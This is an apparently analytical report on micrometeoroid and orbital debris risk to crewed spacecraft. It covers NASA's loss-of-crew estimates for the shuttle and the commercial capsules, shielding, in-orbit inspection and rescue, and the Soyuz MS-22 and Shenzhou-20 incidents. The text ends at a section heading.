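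Any estimate worse than 1 in 200 required a decision by NASA's leadership. Harwood (2009) reported in *Improved odds ease NASA's concerns about space debris* that the estimate had improved to 1 in 221 within about a week. Analysts had at first assumed twice as much wreckage as their computer model predicted. Radar confirmed the doubled figure for the Iridium satellite, but the Russian satellite had produced only the predicted amount. The analysts also had a more detailed plan of the shuttle's orientation, and they now counted the telescope in the cargo bay as a shield for part of the wing.

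The estimated risk for the three most recent flights to the station, which orbits much lower than Hubble, was between 1 in 332 and 1 in 339. Estimates for earlier Hubble flights ranged from 1 in 150 in 1993 to 1 in 761 in 1999. Hauck's committee had been told that the highest prediction to date was 1 in 200, so analysts presumably recalculated the 1993 figure later. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme, called the 1 in 200 limit "a fairly arbitrary number", chosen to make sure that the right people discussed the risk.

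| Shuttle estimate | MMOD risk | Total risk | MMOD share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 assessment | Left out | 1 in 145 | None |
| 1995 assessment with the 1996 limit added | 1 in 200 | 1 in 84 | 42% |
| Preliminary study, reported in 2005 | Not reported | Not reported | About half |
| 2006 edition | 1 in 320 | 1 in 67 | 21% |
| 2009 edition | 1 in 277 | 1 in 85 | 31% |
| STS-125, April 2009 | 1 in 221 | About 1 in 80 | 36% |

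The first two totals are medians and the 2006 and 2009 totals are means, so small differences between the rows have little meaning. The large changes came from decisions about what to count and how much damage the vehicle could survive, and from improvements elsewhere in the shuttle.

### Constellation's 1 in 1,000

After the Columbia accident, the head of NASA's astronaut office urged the agency to hold future spacecraft to no more than one fatal accident in 1,000 flights, according to Fox Business. A 2005 study concluded that this was feasible, and the Constellation program adopted it as a goal. The goal was meant to make the new vehicles about ten times as safe as the shuttle.

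Constellation's designers gave up the goal of 1 in 1,000 once they began to examine individual hazards. The safety panel's minutes, quoted by Bergin, call it "an impossible number to meet" and single out the threat from MMOD. Constellation fell back to 1 in 270. The panel doubted even that figure, but NASA said it could do no better. The commercial programme then inherited the number.

A goal of 1 in 1,000 allows a risk of 0.1 per cent for the whole mission. Around 2009, the calculated MMOD risk alone was about 0.3 per cent for a shuttle flight to the station, for a visit of roughly two weeks. To meet the goal, a vehicle that stayed for 210 days would have needed a far lower MMOD risk per day than the shuttle's, even if its launch and landing had carried no risk.

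MMOD may not have been the only obstacle to Constellation's 2005 goal of 1 in 1,000. The capsules' later allowance for ascent and entry alone was 1 in 500, twice the total risk in that goal, so a capsule that used all of it would have missed the goal even with no debris in orbit. A good vehicle may do better than its allowance, but the comparison suggests that the goal was also optimistic given the risks from rockets and parachutes.

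The figure of 1 in 270 thus began as a judgement of what designers could achieve. The commercial programme later struggled to reach it, as Constellation had struggled to reach a more ambitious target.

### What remains for 210 days in orbit

The limits on the capsules can be treated as a budget. A mission held to 1 in 270 may have a total LOC probability of 0.370 per cent. If ascent and entry use their full allowance of 1 in 500, they take 0.200 per cent:

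0.370% − 0.200% = 0.170%, or about 1 in 587

This remainder must cover every hazard of the orbital phase, including fires, failures of the capsule's own systems and docking accidents. If hazards other than MMOD accounted for 0.030 per cent, a risk of about 1 in 710 would be left for MMOD.

Spread evenly over 210 days, the capsule's limit of 1 in 587 for all orbital hazards comes to about 1 in 123,000 per day. The 2009 shuttle assessment gave an MMOD risk of 1 in 277 for a flight of 11.4 days, or about 1 in 3,200 per day. The capsule's daily risk from all orbital hazards must therefore be about 39 times lower than the shuttle's daily risk from impacts alone. At the shuttle's rate, a 210-day flight would have had about a 1 in 16 chance of a fatal impact.

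Much of that reduction comes from the capsule's size. The shuttle had broad wings with fragile leading edges and exposed far more surface to the particles, so Bergin expected MMOD to be less of a problem for the capsules. But the shuttle figure included credit for inspection, repair and rescue, which the contractors' limit for the capsules does not allow.

The budget also makes MMOD likely to account for a large share of the risk in any vehicle that meets the limits. NASA set a separate limit for ascent and entry but none for the time in orbit, so a company that builds a safer rocket can accept more risk from debris. If it reduced the combined risk of ascent and entry to 1 in 1,000, the risk allowed in orbit would grow to 0.270 per cent, or about 1 in 370. Orbital hazards could then make up 73 per cent of the total, up from 46 per cent, and the mission would still meet the overall limit of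 1 in 270.

### Debris at the station's altitude

*MMOD Risk to the International Space Station*, which Hyde, Lear and Cline presented in 2025, gives the most detailed recent calculation for the station's orbit. They used NASA's BUMPER code with the current debris and meteoroid models to calculate the chance that a particle penetrates a critical part of the station between 1998 and 2030. Critical parts included the crew module walls, pressurised tanks, windows and the gyroscopes that control the station's orientation. The expected number of penetrations was 1.54, which gives a 78.6 per cent chance of at least one.

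Nobody has found a penetration so far. But the same formula gives a 21 per cent chance of no penetrations in the entire 32 years, so the clean record is only mild evidence against the model. A very small hole could also escape notice, because equipment covers most of the inner walls and the crew might attribute a slow loss of air to leaks they already know about.

Most of the calculated risk comes from particles that are barely visible. In the debris model's output for 2025 at 400 kilometres, the flux falls roughly a hundredfold between particle sizes of one and two millimetres, then less steeply up to one centimetre. The Russian Soyuz and Progress vehicles, whose weakest areas generally fail when hit by particles smaller than two millimetres, account for 71 per cent of the expected penetrations. The better-shielded American segment, which includes the European and Japanese modules, accounts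 for under 8 per cent. Fifteen areas that make up less than 4 per cent of the station's surface account for 60 per cent of the risk.

Man-made debris contributes 73 per cent of the expected penetrations and meteoroids the rest. Particles denser than 6 grams per cubic centimetre, which are mainly steel and copper, account for about two thirds of the total. The model's flux for particles around a millimetre in size could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Hyde and colleagues estimate that this uncertainty alone could put debris's overall share anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent.

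The environment also changes from year to year. According to Christiansen, the main influences on debris are explosions, collisions, the launch rate and atmospheric drag, which varies with solar activity. The station's protection requirements date from its design and refer to environment models that are now obsolete. Hyde and colleagues therefore did not check their result against those requirements. They attribute the relatively high calculated risk to the difference between the old and current fluxes.

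The figure counts penetrations over three decades, not deaths, so it can't be read as a risk to the crews of Dragon or Starliner. It also excludes the American crew vehicles, because earlier work had shown that they added little to the station's total. That earlier result covers only penetrations, not how many craters the same particles might leave in a capsule's heat shield.

### How NASA and its safety panel rate the risk

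NASA regards MMOD as a top risk to the crew, the station's structure and visiting vehicles, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Risks to Sustaining ISS Operations through 2030* (2024). The agency has accepted part of this risk and plans no further shielding for the station, because of the cost and technical difficulty.

The inspector general says the shields on the American segment protect against debris of three centimetres and smaller. But Hyde and colleagues write that even the enhanced shields on many forward-facing areas generally stop aluminium particles of only about one centimetre at 7 kilometres per second. The station can manoeuvre to avoid objects larger than about ten centimetres, and had done so 38 times by February 2024. On either account, some debris is too large for the shields to stop and too small to be tracked reliably.

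The inspector general was also concerned about what would happen after a serious hit on a docked capsule. NASA has no replacement vehicle ready to launch on short notice because of high costs and a limited budget. The inspector general's office recommended written plans for bringing a crew home if a Dragon or Starliner was too damaged to use, and NASA agreed.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has put other dangers first. The station section of its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) covers cracks and air leaks in the tunnel of a Russian module, spacesuits well beyond their design life, and the budget, but does not mention MMOD. The panel writes that NASA has given the cracks and leaks its highest possible risk rating.

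In spring 2025 the panel's Richard Williams said the station had entered the riskiest period of its existence and named the leaks as one of the panel's highest concerns. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Worried About Aging ISS, Need for Successor* reports that the panel kept most of its discussion of the commercial capsules private at that meeting. The panel's public remarks therefore give little indication of how it views the MMOD risk to those vehicles.

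The panel's next annual report, published in February 2026, identified a shortage of resources and the cracking in the Russian module as the most immediate dangers to the station, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's assessment that budget cuts had pushed the station "to the brink of safe operations".

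The two ratings are compatible because the inspector general was describing NASA's view of a permanent hazard, while the panel was ranking problems by urgency. As with the shuttle in 2009, an item can move in such a ranking even if its own risk stays the same, and here the cracks and the budget had become worse.

The budget cuts can also raise the MMOD risk directly. Military & Aerospace Electronics lists longer crew rotations among the cuts' effects, and a capsule docked for 210 days instead of 180 would suffer, on average, a sixth more damaging impacts.

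## What shielding, inspection and rescue can remove

Engineers and mission planners can act at each step from an impact to the loss of a crew. The choice of docking port, the station's orientation and the length of the stay affect how many particles hit the capsule. Shielding makes a hit less likely to cause critical damage. Inspection, repair and a replacement vehicle can save a crew whose capsule already has critical damage.

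### The redesigned capsules

Under the 2015 requirement, NASA itself has to close the gap between 1 in 200 and 1 in 270 with measures in flight. Programme officials told GAO that Boeing and SpaceX had also added debris shielding to their vehicle designs to improve their LOC values.

In November 2017, Lisa Colloredo, then deputy manager of the commercial crew programme, similarly told a NASA advisory committee that the companies had "both done a lot of redesign work" (Foust, 2017, *NASA Expects Commercial Crew Providers to Achieve Safety Requirements*). The changes included sturdier heat protection. A month earlier, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had noted that attention to the worst cases had led both companies to better design decisions, though protection against MMOD was still the biggest challenge.

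After the redesign, the programme still counted failure to meet the 1 in 270 limit among its top risks in July 2018, as it had since 2015.

### What limits a shield

Mass is the most general limit on shielding, because a capsule can carry only so much into orbit. Sharma and Baskar (2025) review shielding materials in *Space Environment and Debris*. Metals are heavy and can be brittle, while polymers degrade under repeated impacts, so researchers are trying composites of the two.

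The safety gained from each added kilogram of shielding depends on which particles the shield already stops. In NASA's debris model, the flux at the station's altitude falls roughly a hundredfold as particle size increases from one to two millimetres. In that range, engineers can halve the number of critical hits by raising the critical diameter by about 11 per cent. According to the ballistic limit equation, this requires making a Whipple shield's rear wall about 17 per cent thicker.

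The flux falls less steeply for larger particles. If it fell with the square of their size, halving the critical hits would take a wall 68 per cent thicker, and halving them again would take one nearly three times as thick as the original. Reinforcing a weak spot therefore takes little extra material at first, but further reductions in critical hits soon take much more.

Some parts of a capsule can't carry a bumper. The surface of a heat shield has to face the hot gas during re-entry, so any sheet mounted in front of it must come off before then. A docking seal has to press against bare metal, and a window has to stay transparent. Sharma and Baskar report that a meteoroid about 0.2 millimetres across, moving at 23 kilometres per second, left the largest crater on record in a shuttle window, more than 13 millimetres long.

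Engineers can sometimes make the damage survivable when they cannot keep a particle out. The leading edges of the shuttle's wings were made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. *Risk Mitigation*, another chapter of the 1997 National Academies Press review by Hauck's committee, reports that NASA decided to add layers of ceramic fibre behind the existing insulation in the hottest part of the edge. The layers weighed about 77 kilograms and were supposed to let the shuttle survive re-entry with a hole 6.3 millimetres wide in the lower side of the edge.

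Radiators need both kinds of protection because they have to face open space to shed heat and their coolant runs through thin tubes. After a shuttle flight in 1997, technicians found that a steel particle had made a crater just over halfway through the 0.9-millimetre wall of one tube. Hyde, Christiansen and colleagues write in *Micrometeoroid and Orbital Debris Threat Mitigation Techniques for the Space Shuttle Orbiter* that a leak would probably have ended the mission early.

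NASA laid strips of aluminium half a millimetre thick along the coolant tubes to stop some particles, and installed valves that could isolate a leak and limit the loss of coolant when a particle got through. The strips and valves added 30 kilograms, and NASA estimated that they cut the worst-case risk of an early return about tenfold.

### Docking port, orientation and length of stay

The damage the shuttle suffered depended heavily on its orientation. The hazard to its radiators was 16 times greater when the open cargo bay faced forward than when it faced the Earth. Flight rules therefore required crews to fly with the bay facing the Earth and the nose not pointing forward, unless the mission needed another orientation.

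No single orientation protected every part. On some flights to the Russian station Mir, planners chose orientations that were good for the radiators but raised the predicted risk of a critical impact. Hauck's committee warned that NASA could give more weight to familiar minor damage, such as pitted windows, than to serious damage that had not happened yet.

The committee expected the International Space Station to increase the risk to the shuttle. The planned docking position put the shuttle in the orientation with the highest predicted risk of critical penetration, and the station's power and temperature control needs made that orientation hard to change. NASA later changed it by turning the whole station around, so that it flew backwards while a shuttle was docked. The station then blocked many particles, and the most sensitive parts of the shuttle's heat shield faced away from most of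 the rest.

Hyde and colleagues calculate that this cut the shuttle's overall MMOD risk to a third for the same number of docked hours. But the expected number of window replacements rose from one to three per mission, and the risk of a radiator leak rose from 1 in 360 to 1 in 120. NASA accepted more repairs and a higher chance of an early return to make a fatal re-entry less likely.

The same manoeuvre would suit a capsule less well, because a capsule stays for months, whereas a shuttle stayed for days. Many of the station's forward-facing areas carry enhanced shields, so flying backwards for most of the year would expose less protected parts. Planners can more easily choose a docking port sheltered by neighbouring modules.

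NASA can also shorten the stay. Suppose a hypothetical capsule just meets a loss-of-crew target of 1 in 200, with a 0.30 per cent risk from MMOD over 210 days and 0.20 per cent from everything else. To reach 1 in 270, or 0.37 per cent, NASA has to remove 0.13 percentage points. Shortening the stay to 180 days would lower the MMOD risk to 0.26 per cent and close a third of the gap, and shortening it to about 119 days would close all of it.

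But the station needs a crew all year round, so shorter stays mean more launches and landings. Suppose launch and landing account for all of the other 0.20 per cent. If crews change every 210 days, their risks add up to about 0.87 per cent per year. If they change every 119 days, the total is about 1.13 per cent, even though each mission now meets the stricter limit. Because NASA's limit applies to each mission, shorter stays can improve the LOC value while increasing the expected number of deaths over the life of the station.

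### The shuttle's inspections after Columbia

In 1997 Hauck's committee recommended that NASA reconsider surveying the outside of the shuttle in orbit. Much of the damage particles could do would not harm the crew until re-entry, so there was time to find it and perhaps repair it. The shuttle carried its robotic arm on 80 to 90 per cent of planned missions, and the arm's cameras could view large portions of the critical areas. NASA had developed a spray foam for repairing heat-shield tiles before the first shuttle flight, but never carried it because the agency was confident that the tiles would hold.

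NASA introduced the new inspections after losing Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam had made a hole in the leading edge of the left wing, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. The foam was not orbital debris, but inspections that can find such a hole can also find one made by a particle in orbit.

From 2005, each shuttle bound for the station turned a full somersault before docking so that the station's crew could photograph its heat shield. The shuttle's crew also used a 15-metre boom with cameras and laser sensors to inspect the nose and the edges of the wings. An early inspection couldn't find damage from later impacts, so in 2006 NASA added a second one as late in the mission as possible. Hyde and colleagues estimated that this late inspection could remove up to half of the critical MMOD risk on a typical flight.

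The sensors could make out marks as small as two millimetres, barely small enough to find the smallest damage on NASA's list of failure criteria, a patch of exposed material 2.3 millimetres wide. A piece of debris less than half a millimetre across could cause such damage at 7 kilometres per second. The list came from tests in which NASA fired particles at samples of the wing material and then heated the samples as re-entry would. In some areas, the heat burned through pits that had only partly penetrated the material.

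If inspectors found critical damage, astronauts could try to repair it on a spacewalk. They carried a heat-resistant sealant for small cracks and lost coating, which they would apply with a caulking gun and putty knife. They also had a flexible cover plate for holes 13 to 100 millimetres wide, which fastened through the hole like a toggle bolt. Hauck's committee had expected repairs to the wing edges to be very difficult, because any patch would have to withstand the heat of re-entry.

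The last resort was to leave the crew on the station until a second shuttle could fetch them. That plan depended on how long the station's supplies would last with the extra people and how quickly NASA could prepare the rescue flight.

### Inspecting a docked capsule

For the new capsules, GAO describes using cameras on the station to look for damage. This is cheaper than the shuttle's boom, and a capsule is much smaller to survey. But the main heat shield is hard to see because it is at the capsule's base, facing the trunk on Crew Dragon and the service module on Starliner. These sections stay attached until shortly before re-entry, so they shelter the heat shield from many particles but also hide much of it from outside cameras. The side walls, which have lighter heat protection, are easier to view.

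An astronaut on a spacewalk can look more closely, but the safety panel cautioned, in minutes that Bergin quotes, that inspection by spacewalk carries its own risk. That risk may not appear in the LOC value, which covers accidents that begin with the transport system. An astronaut could die while checking an undamaged capsule, and the inspection would still improve the capsule's calculated safety.

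The robotic arm avoids that danger, provided its cameras can resolve the smallest damage that matters. The shuttle's two-millimetre limit can't be used to set the requirement for a capsule, because their heat shields are made of different materials.

### How often inspection and rescue must succeed

Finding the damage helps only if the crew can then avoid riding home with it. The two chances therefore multiply:

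remaining risk = risk of critical damage × (1 − chance of detection × chance of a safe way home)

Critical damage here means damage that would kill the crew if nobody dealt with it. A safe way home may be a repaired capsule, a replacement, or seats in another vehicle.

The hypothetical capsule described above has a 0.30 per cent risk from MMOD and 0.20 per cent from other causes. The other causes stay the same, so the MMOD risk has to fall to 0.17 per cent for the total to reach 1 in 270:

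0.30% × (1 − 0.43) = 0.17%

Detection and rescue must therefore succeed together about 43 per cent of the time. The table shows the detection rate needed for different chances of getting the crew home.

| Chance of a safe way home once damage is found | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 86% |
| Below 43% | Not achievable |

At its best, the shuttle's late inspection removed a slightly larger share than this. The requirement is therefore not absurd, but the shuttle needed a purpose-built boom, trained image analysts and a survey of the most vulnerable surfaces near the end of each flight to achieve that.

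The answer also depends on MMOD's share of the capsule's risk, and NASA can reach 1 in 270 by inspecting for debris damage only because that share is large. If MMOD accounted for half of the 0.50 per cent total, inspection and rescue would have to succeed 52 per cent of the time. If it accounted for only 0.20 per cent, they would have to succeed 65 per cent of the time. If it accounted for less than 0.13 per cent, even perfect inspection and rescue would not be enough to meet the target.

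The timing of an inspection also limits how much damage it can find. If particles arrive at a steady rate and inspectors examine the capsule once, on day 105 of 210, half of the damaging hits come afterwards. Even flawless cameras then detect no more than half of the critical damage, and the chance of a safe way home has to be at least 86 per cent. An inspection on day 200 misses only the last 5 per cent of hits.

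If a vehicle that also serves as a lifeboat were inspected only once, late in the mission, damage from the first month would stay hidden for half a year, and the crew might have to evacuate in the meantime. Monthly surveys would solve most of this problem. If the last survey took place no more than 30 days before departure, at most about 14 per cent of the damaging hits would come after it.

### The Soyuz coolant leak of December 2022

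On 14 December 2022, the Russian capsule Soyuz MS-22 began spraying coolant while docked at the International Space Station. According to The Space Review, viewers who had tuned in for a spacewalk saw the leak on NASA's broadcast. It continued until all the coolant was gone. The capsule had brought cosmonauts Sergey Prokopyev and Dmitri Petelin and NASA astronaut Frank Rubio to the station in September, and they had planned to return in it in March. Without coolant, the cabin could overheat on the way down.

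On 11 January 2023 the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, announced that it would send up an empty Soyuz as a replacement, according to DW's *Russia to send replacement spacecraft to fetch ISS crew* (2023). Sergei Krikalev, who headed its human spaceflight programmes, called a repair "so difficult and so risky" that a new vehicle was the safer choice, according to Spaceflight Now's *Russia to launch replacement for damaged Soyuz crew ship at space station* (2023). The replacement, Soyuz MS-23, lifted off on 24 February (Michigan Public, 2023), 72 days after the leak. The three men came home in it in September, about six months later than planned.

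During those ten weeks they had no fully working lifeboat. SpaceNews reports that, for an emergency, the two agencies were considering putting one or more of the three in the docked Crew Dragon, in place of cargo, and the others in the damaged Soyuz, which would be less likely to overheat with fewer people aboard. A crew that could wait until late February therefore had a much better chance of getting home safely than one that had to leave in January.

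Both agencies at first blamed a micrometeoroid for the hole, which was about a millimetre across. Krikalev said that it had probably struck at about 7 kilometres per second and that ground tests supported this explanation. Joel Montalbano, NASA's station programme manager, agreed and added that the manufacturing records showed no defect in the radiator. Some Russian officials had earlier linked the strike to the Geminid meteor shower, but according to The Space Review they offered little or no evidence.

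The case for a natural particle rather than debris was weaker. Krikalev argued that an object moving at 7 kilometres per second would not have stayed in orbit. But debris typically hits the station at around 10 kilometres per second, so the speed does not rule out debris unless the particle also came from an unusual direction.

In February 2023 a second Russian vehicle at the station, the cargo ship Progress MS-21, also lost its coolant. Photographs showed a hole 12 millimetres wide. Roscosmos attributed it to an external impact and ruled out a manufacturing flaw, according to RFE/RL's *Roskosmos Says Russian Spacecraft Leak Caused By External Impact*. The article adds that the new leak had raised doubts about the explanation for the first. Spaceflight Now's *Russia blames Progress leak on ‘external influences’* reports that it was unclear whether Roscosmos officials still believed the micrometeoroid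 explanation, and that NASA was analysing the data itself.

The doubt was reasonable. If particles punctured a docked Russian vehicle's cooling system once in ten years on average, the chance of a second puncture within two months of the first would be about 1 in 60. A fault shared by two related vehicles would make two leaks so close together much less surprising. This does not prove there was a fault, because rare coincidences happen and the true puncture rate is uncertain. NASA's calculation for the station does rate Soyuz and Progress as the most vulnerable vehicles there.

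The cause of the leak matters for the LOC calculation, because a manufacturing fault would count among the vehicle's other failures and no shield would prevent it. The cause matters less for judging the rescue, since the crew lost a working capsule and got home in another either way. The leak was also unusually easy to detect, because a cloud of coolant is visible from a distance, unlike a crater in a heat shield.

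### The cracked window of Shenzhou-20

In November 2025, damage to a return capsule prevented a crew at China's Tiangong space station from using it. Shenzhou-20's commander, Chen Dong, noticed a mark on a window during his final checks, one day before he and his two crewmates were to leave. Shine's *How China responds to cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20* dates the discovery to 5 November, but China Daily's *Debris-hit spacecraft returns after 270 days in orbit* gives 4 November, with the return planned for the 5th. China Daily's dates fit better with the nine-day delay that Michigan Public (2025) reports, since the crew landed on 14 November.

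According to Shine, the mark was small and triangular. The crew photographed it from inside, and the station's robotic arm took pictures from outside. Engineers on the ground concluded that some of the cracks went through the outermost of the window's three panes. That pane is part of the capsule's heat protection, and the two behind it hold the cabin's air.

The engineers feared that the cracks would spread during re-entry and the outer pane would come off. The inner panes might then fail, letting cabin air out and hot gas in. On 8 November officials judged the capsule unsafe for a crew. The China Manned Space Agency announced on 14 November that an impact by space debris had most likely caused the cracks, as CGTN's *China's Shenzhou-20 spacecraft found unfit for crewed return* (2025) reports. Engineers inferred an impact by a particle less than a millimetre wide from the damage and from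 a review that found no flaw in the design, so debris remains a probable cause.

The crew came home that same day in Shenzhou-21, the capsule that had just brought its replacements. China had planned to keep that capsule at the station until the end of the new crew's mission, then expected in April 2026, according to Scientific American's *Stranded Chinese Astronauts Return to Earth, but Space Junk Threats Remain*. The rescue thus moved the danger to the new crew, whose three members had no safe vehicle for an evacuation until the empty Shenzhou-22 arrived on 25 November, 11 days later.

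The formula above leaves out this transferred risk. Suppose a station has a 1 per cent chance per year of an emergency that forces everyone to leave. The chance of such an emergency is about 1 in 3,300 over 11 days without a lifeboat, and about 1 in 500 over the 72 days between the Soyuz leak and the launch of its replacement. Both figures are small compared with the danger of riding home in a capsule with critical damage, and they apply only on the rare missions where a rescue is needed. But the risk grows with the wait, so a quick replacement is worth more than a slow one.

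Shenzhou-22 also carried a device for reinforcing the window. On 9 December two astronauts went outside to inspect the damage. One of them, Zhang Lu, later said the high-definition camera on his new spacesuit had taken very clear pictures, which gave the ground team a reliable basis for assessing and repairing the window, according to *神舟二十飞船受损舷窗高清照如何拍摄？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The crew then fitted the device from inside the capsule.

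Shenzhou-20 landed without a crew on 19 January 2026, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Repaired Shenzhou-20 Returns to Earth Empty* (2026) reports that the items inside were in good condition. Inspectors at the landing site found the exterior "generally normal" (David 2026). The landing is evidence that the repaired window could survive re-entry, but it can't show what would have happened to three people in the unrepaired capsule on 5 November. The damage may have been less dangerous than the engineers feared, but they had good reason not to risk a crew when another vehicle was available.

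Both crews survived, but two cases cannot establish how often inspection works. They became known because someone saw the damage. A critical crater that nobody notices during the mission leads to no rescue and is discovered only after landing or in an accident. Neither discovery came from a routine camera survey of a heat shield. The Soyuz leak was clearly visible on a live broadcast, and Chen found the mark on a window he was already checking.

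The two responses differed most in speed. China launched its replacement three weeks after Chen found the cracks, because it keeps a rocket and a capsule ready at the launch site for this purpose. NASA has no crew vehicle on standby, as its inspector general pointed out in 2024. If debris disabled a docked Dragon or Starliner, its crew would have to find places in the other vehicles at the station or wait for a company to prepare a replacement.

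## Whether the crew vehicles missed or met their target

According to NASA, both capsules met their loss-of-crew (LOC) requirement after years of estimates that fell short. The Commercial Crew Program documented this for Boeing in August 2019 and for SpaceX in March 2020, according to GAO. In May 2020, NASA put the LOC probability for Demo-2, Crew Dragon's first flight with astronauts, at 1 in 276, just within the limit of 1 in 270.

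Whether a capsule met its target could depend on the rules used to judge it. In 2018, NASA officials planned to judge the capsules against three different limits, using two debris models, and they disagreed about whether inspections in orbit should count.

### The shortfall from 2015 to 2018

The safety panel's report for 2015 found that the designs fell short of the loss-of-crew target of 1 in 270, according to Popular Science's *First Crewed Private Spaceflights May Not Fly In 2017*. The article added that the standard was being relaxed to 1 in 200, but that change applied only to the companies' share, and the limit for the whole mission stayed at 1 in 270.

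At a meeting on 25 May 2017, panel member Donald McErlean called the LOC estimate "the number one safety-related concern for the program". Foust reported in *Commercial Crew Vehicles May Fall Short of Safety Threshold* (2017) that neither company had yet reached the required value. McErlean also said he knew of no area where spending even a small amount of money could have made either company's vehicle considerably safer. If he was right, the companies had already made the cheap improvements, and only expensive changes or NASA's own measures could meet the requirement.

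The panel's minutes from August 2017 give a threshold of 1 in 150 and a requirement of 1 in 270. They then describe both companies' numbers as "somewhat worse than those targets", according to Bergin in *ASAP still has concerns over Commercial Crew LOC risks*. Read literally, this means both capsules were riskier than 1 in 150, the level at which NASA would have to consider ending the programme. The panel more likely meant only the 1 in 270 requirement, because five months later it described the companies' difficulty as reaching 1 in 200 and didn't mention a breach of the threshold.

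That later account, in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report for 2017* (2018), is the clearest statement of the shortfall. The panel thought that neither company would achieve 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, and that both would struggle to reach 1 in 200 for the whole mission without inspections or other measures in flight. The panel's chair repeated this assessment to a House subcommittee the same month (Sanders (2018), in *Prepared Statement*).

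The panel named MMOD damage while docked and the parachutes as the main sources of risk for both vehicles. Parachute failures count towards both limits, but the panel counted damage to a docked capsule only towards the limit for the whole mission. Debris therefore doesn't explain why the panel expected both companies to miss the limit for ascent and entry. But missing that limit also makes the whole-mission limit harder to meet. If the whole-mission limit is 1 in 200, a vehicle has 0.30 per cent left for its time in orbit when ascent and entry carry a risk of 1 in 500, but only 0.25 per cent when they carry a risk of 1 in 400.

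Over the next two years the companies and NASA worked on both problems. Besides the added shielding, NASA had paid for extra parachute tests by April 2018, worth about $27 million at Boeing and $34 million at SpaceX. SpaceX later changed its parachute design after tests showed that the original had too little margin. According to the panel, engineers were also studying how much impact damage the vehicles could tolerate. Such studies can lower the calculated risk without changing the hardware, for example if tests show that a heat shield survives craters that analysts had counted as fatal. When NASA announced in 2020 that Crew Dragon met the requirement, it credited both modelling and design but did not say how much each had contributed.

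### Four assessments of the same metric

In its 2018 review, GAO asked NASA officials how they would decide whether the capsules were safe enough by the LOC measure. It found four different plans:

- The chief of NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance planned to apply the agency's threshold of 1 in 150 at the certification review. He would use the updated debris model, ORDEM 3.0, and would count operational mitigations such as inspections.
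- The programme office planned to apply the requirement of 1 in 270, with the former debris model and no credit for mitigations.
- The contracting officer also gave 1 in 270 without mitigations, but said that SpaceX's contract called for the updated model and Boeing's for the former one.
- The programme's chief safety officer planned to apply 1 in 200, with the updated model and no credit for mitigations. This was the contractors' share, which the programme had introduced after signing the contracts.

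A hypothetical capsule illustrates the effect. Its risk from everything except MMOD is 0.20 per cent. Its MMOD risk is 0.15 per cent under the old model and 0.35 per cent under the updated one. Mitigations remove 40 per cent of the MMOD risk.

| Assessment | Limit | Debris model | Mitigations | Result for the hypothetical capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification | 1 in 150 | Updated | Counted | 1 in 244, passes |
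| Programme office | 1 in 270 | Former | Not counted | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for Boeing | 1 in 270 | Former | Not counted | 1 in 286, passes |
| Contracting officer, for SpaceX | 1 in 270 | Updated | Not counted | 1 in 182, fails |
| Programme's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | Updated | Not counted | 1 in 182, fails |

The contracting officer would pass this capsule under Boeing's contract but fail it under SpaceX's. NASA awarded both contracts in the same month, and GAO does not explain why they differ.

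In one of GAO's own two examples, the programme office finds that neither company meets 1 in 270, but the agency finds that both meet 1 in 150 because it counts mitigations. The looser limit could produce this result without that credit, since a capsule at 1 in 200 would fail the first limit and pass the second even without inspection.

In GAO's other example, the programme office finds that Boeing meets the stricter limit of 1 in 270, but the agency, using the updated debris model, finds that Boeing misses the looser limit of 1 in 150. A capsule with a 0.20 per cent risk from other causes can meet 1 in 270 only if its MMOD risk is at most 0.17 per cent under the older model. For the capsule to miss 1 in 150, that risk must exceed 0.47 per cent under the updated model, which is about 2.7 times as high. If mitigations remove 40 per cent of the MMOD risk, the updated model has to raise it to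 about 4.6 times the older estimate. This is possible, but it requires a much larger change in the estimates than the first example does.

GAO mainly objected that the level of risk NASA would accept depended on which official presented the analysis. It recommended that NASA's chief of safety, the head of its human exploration directorate, the programme's manager and the contracting officer agree on that level in writing before the certification review. NASA partly agreed, conceding that having several documents could be confusing. But it replied that the May 2011 memo and the certification requirements already set out its tolerance for risk, and that the programme was ultimately accountable for meeting the 1 in 270 target. GAO answered that NASA still had not said which debris model to use or whether mitigations should count.

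None of the four assessments compared the risk after mitigations with the limit of 1 in 270, although the panel had described the mission's requirement that way six months earlier. With the updated model, the hypothetical capsule's risk after mitigations is 1 in 244, so it fails to meet the limit. When NASA announced in 2020 that Crew Dragon met the 1 in 270 limit, it counted mitigations, as the panel's description implied.

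### What NASA declared in 2019 and 2020

GAO later closed its recommendation as implemented. It reports that the programme determined a risk tolerance for each company's system and documented that each contractor met the LOC requirement in its contract. GAO gives the dates but not the calculated values, the debris models used or how mitigations were treated. If the contracts were still as the contracting officer had described them in 2018, Boeing met its requirement under the earlier debris model and SpaceX under the updated one. The two results would then be of little use for judging which capsule was safer.

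Boeing's result also predates Starliner's first flight to orbit, an uncrewed test four months later that ended early without reaching the station.

On 22 May 2020, after the review that cleared SpaceX's Demo-2 flight for launch, the programme's manager, Kathy Lueders, told reporters, "Between SpaceX and the operational controls, we are meeting our 1-in-270 requirement" (SpaceNews). NASA spokesperson Josh Finch later gave Spaceflight Now a figure of 1 in 276 and, when asked, confirmed that it included mitigations such as inspecting the docked capsule for MMOD damage.

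NASA estimated Crew Dragon's probability of losing the crew at 1 in 276, or 0.362 per cent, which is about 2 per cent below the limit of 0.370 per cent. It also estimated the probability of losing the mission while the crew returned safely at 1 in 60, against a limit of 1 in 55.

### Whether Crew Dragon met 1 in 270 without inspections

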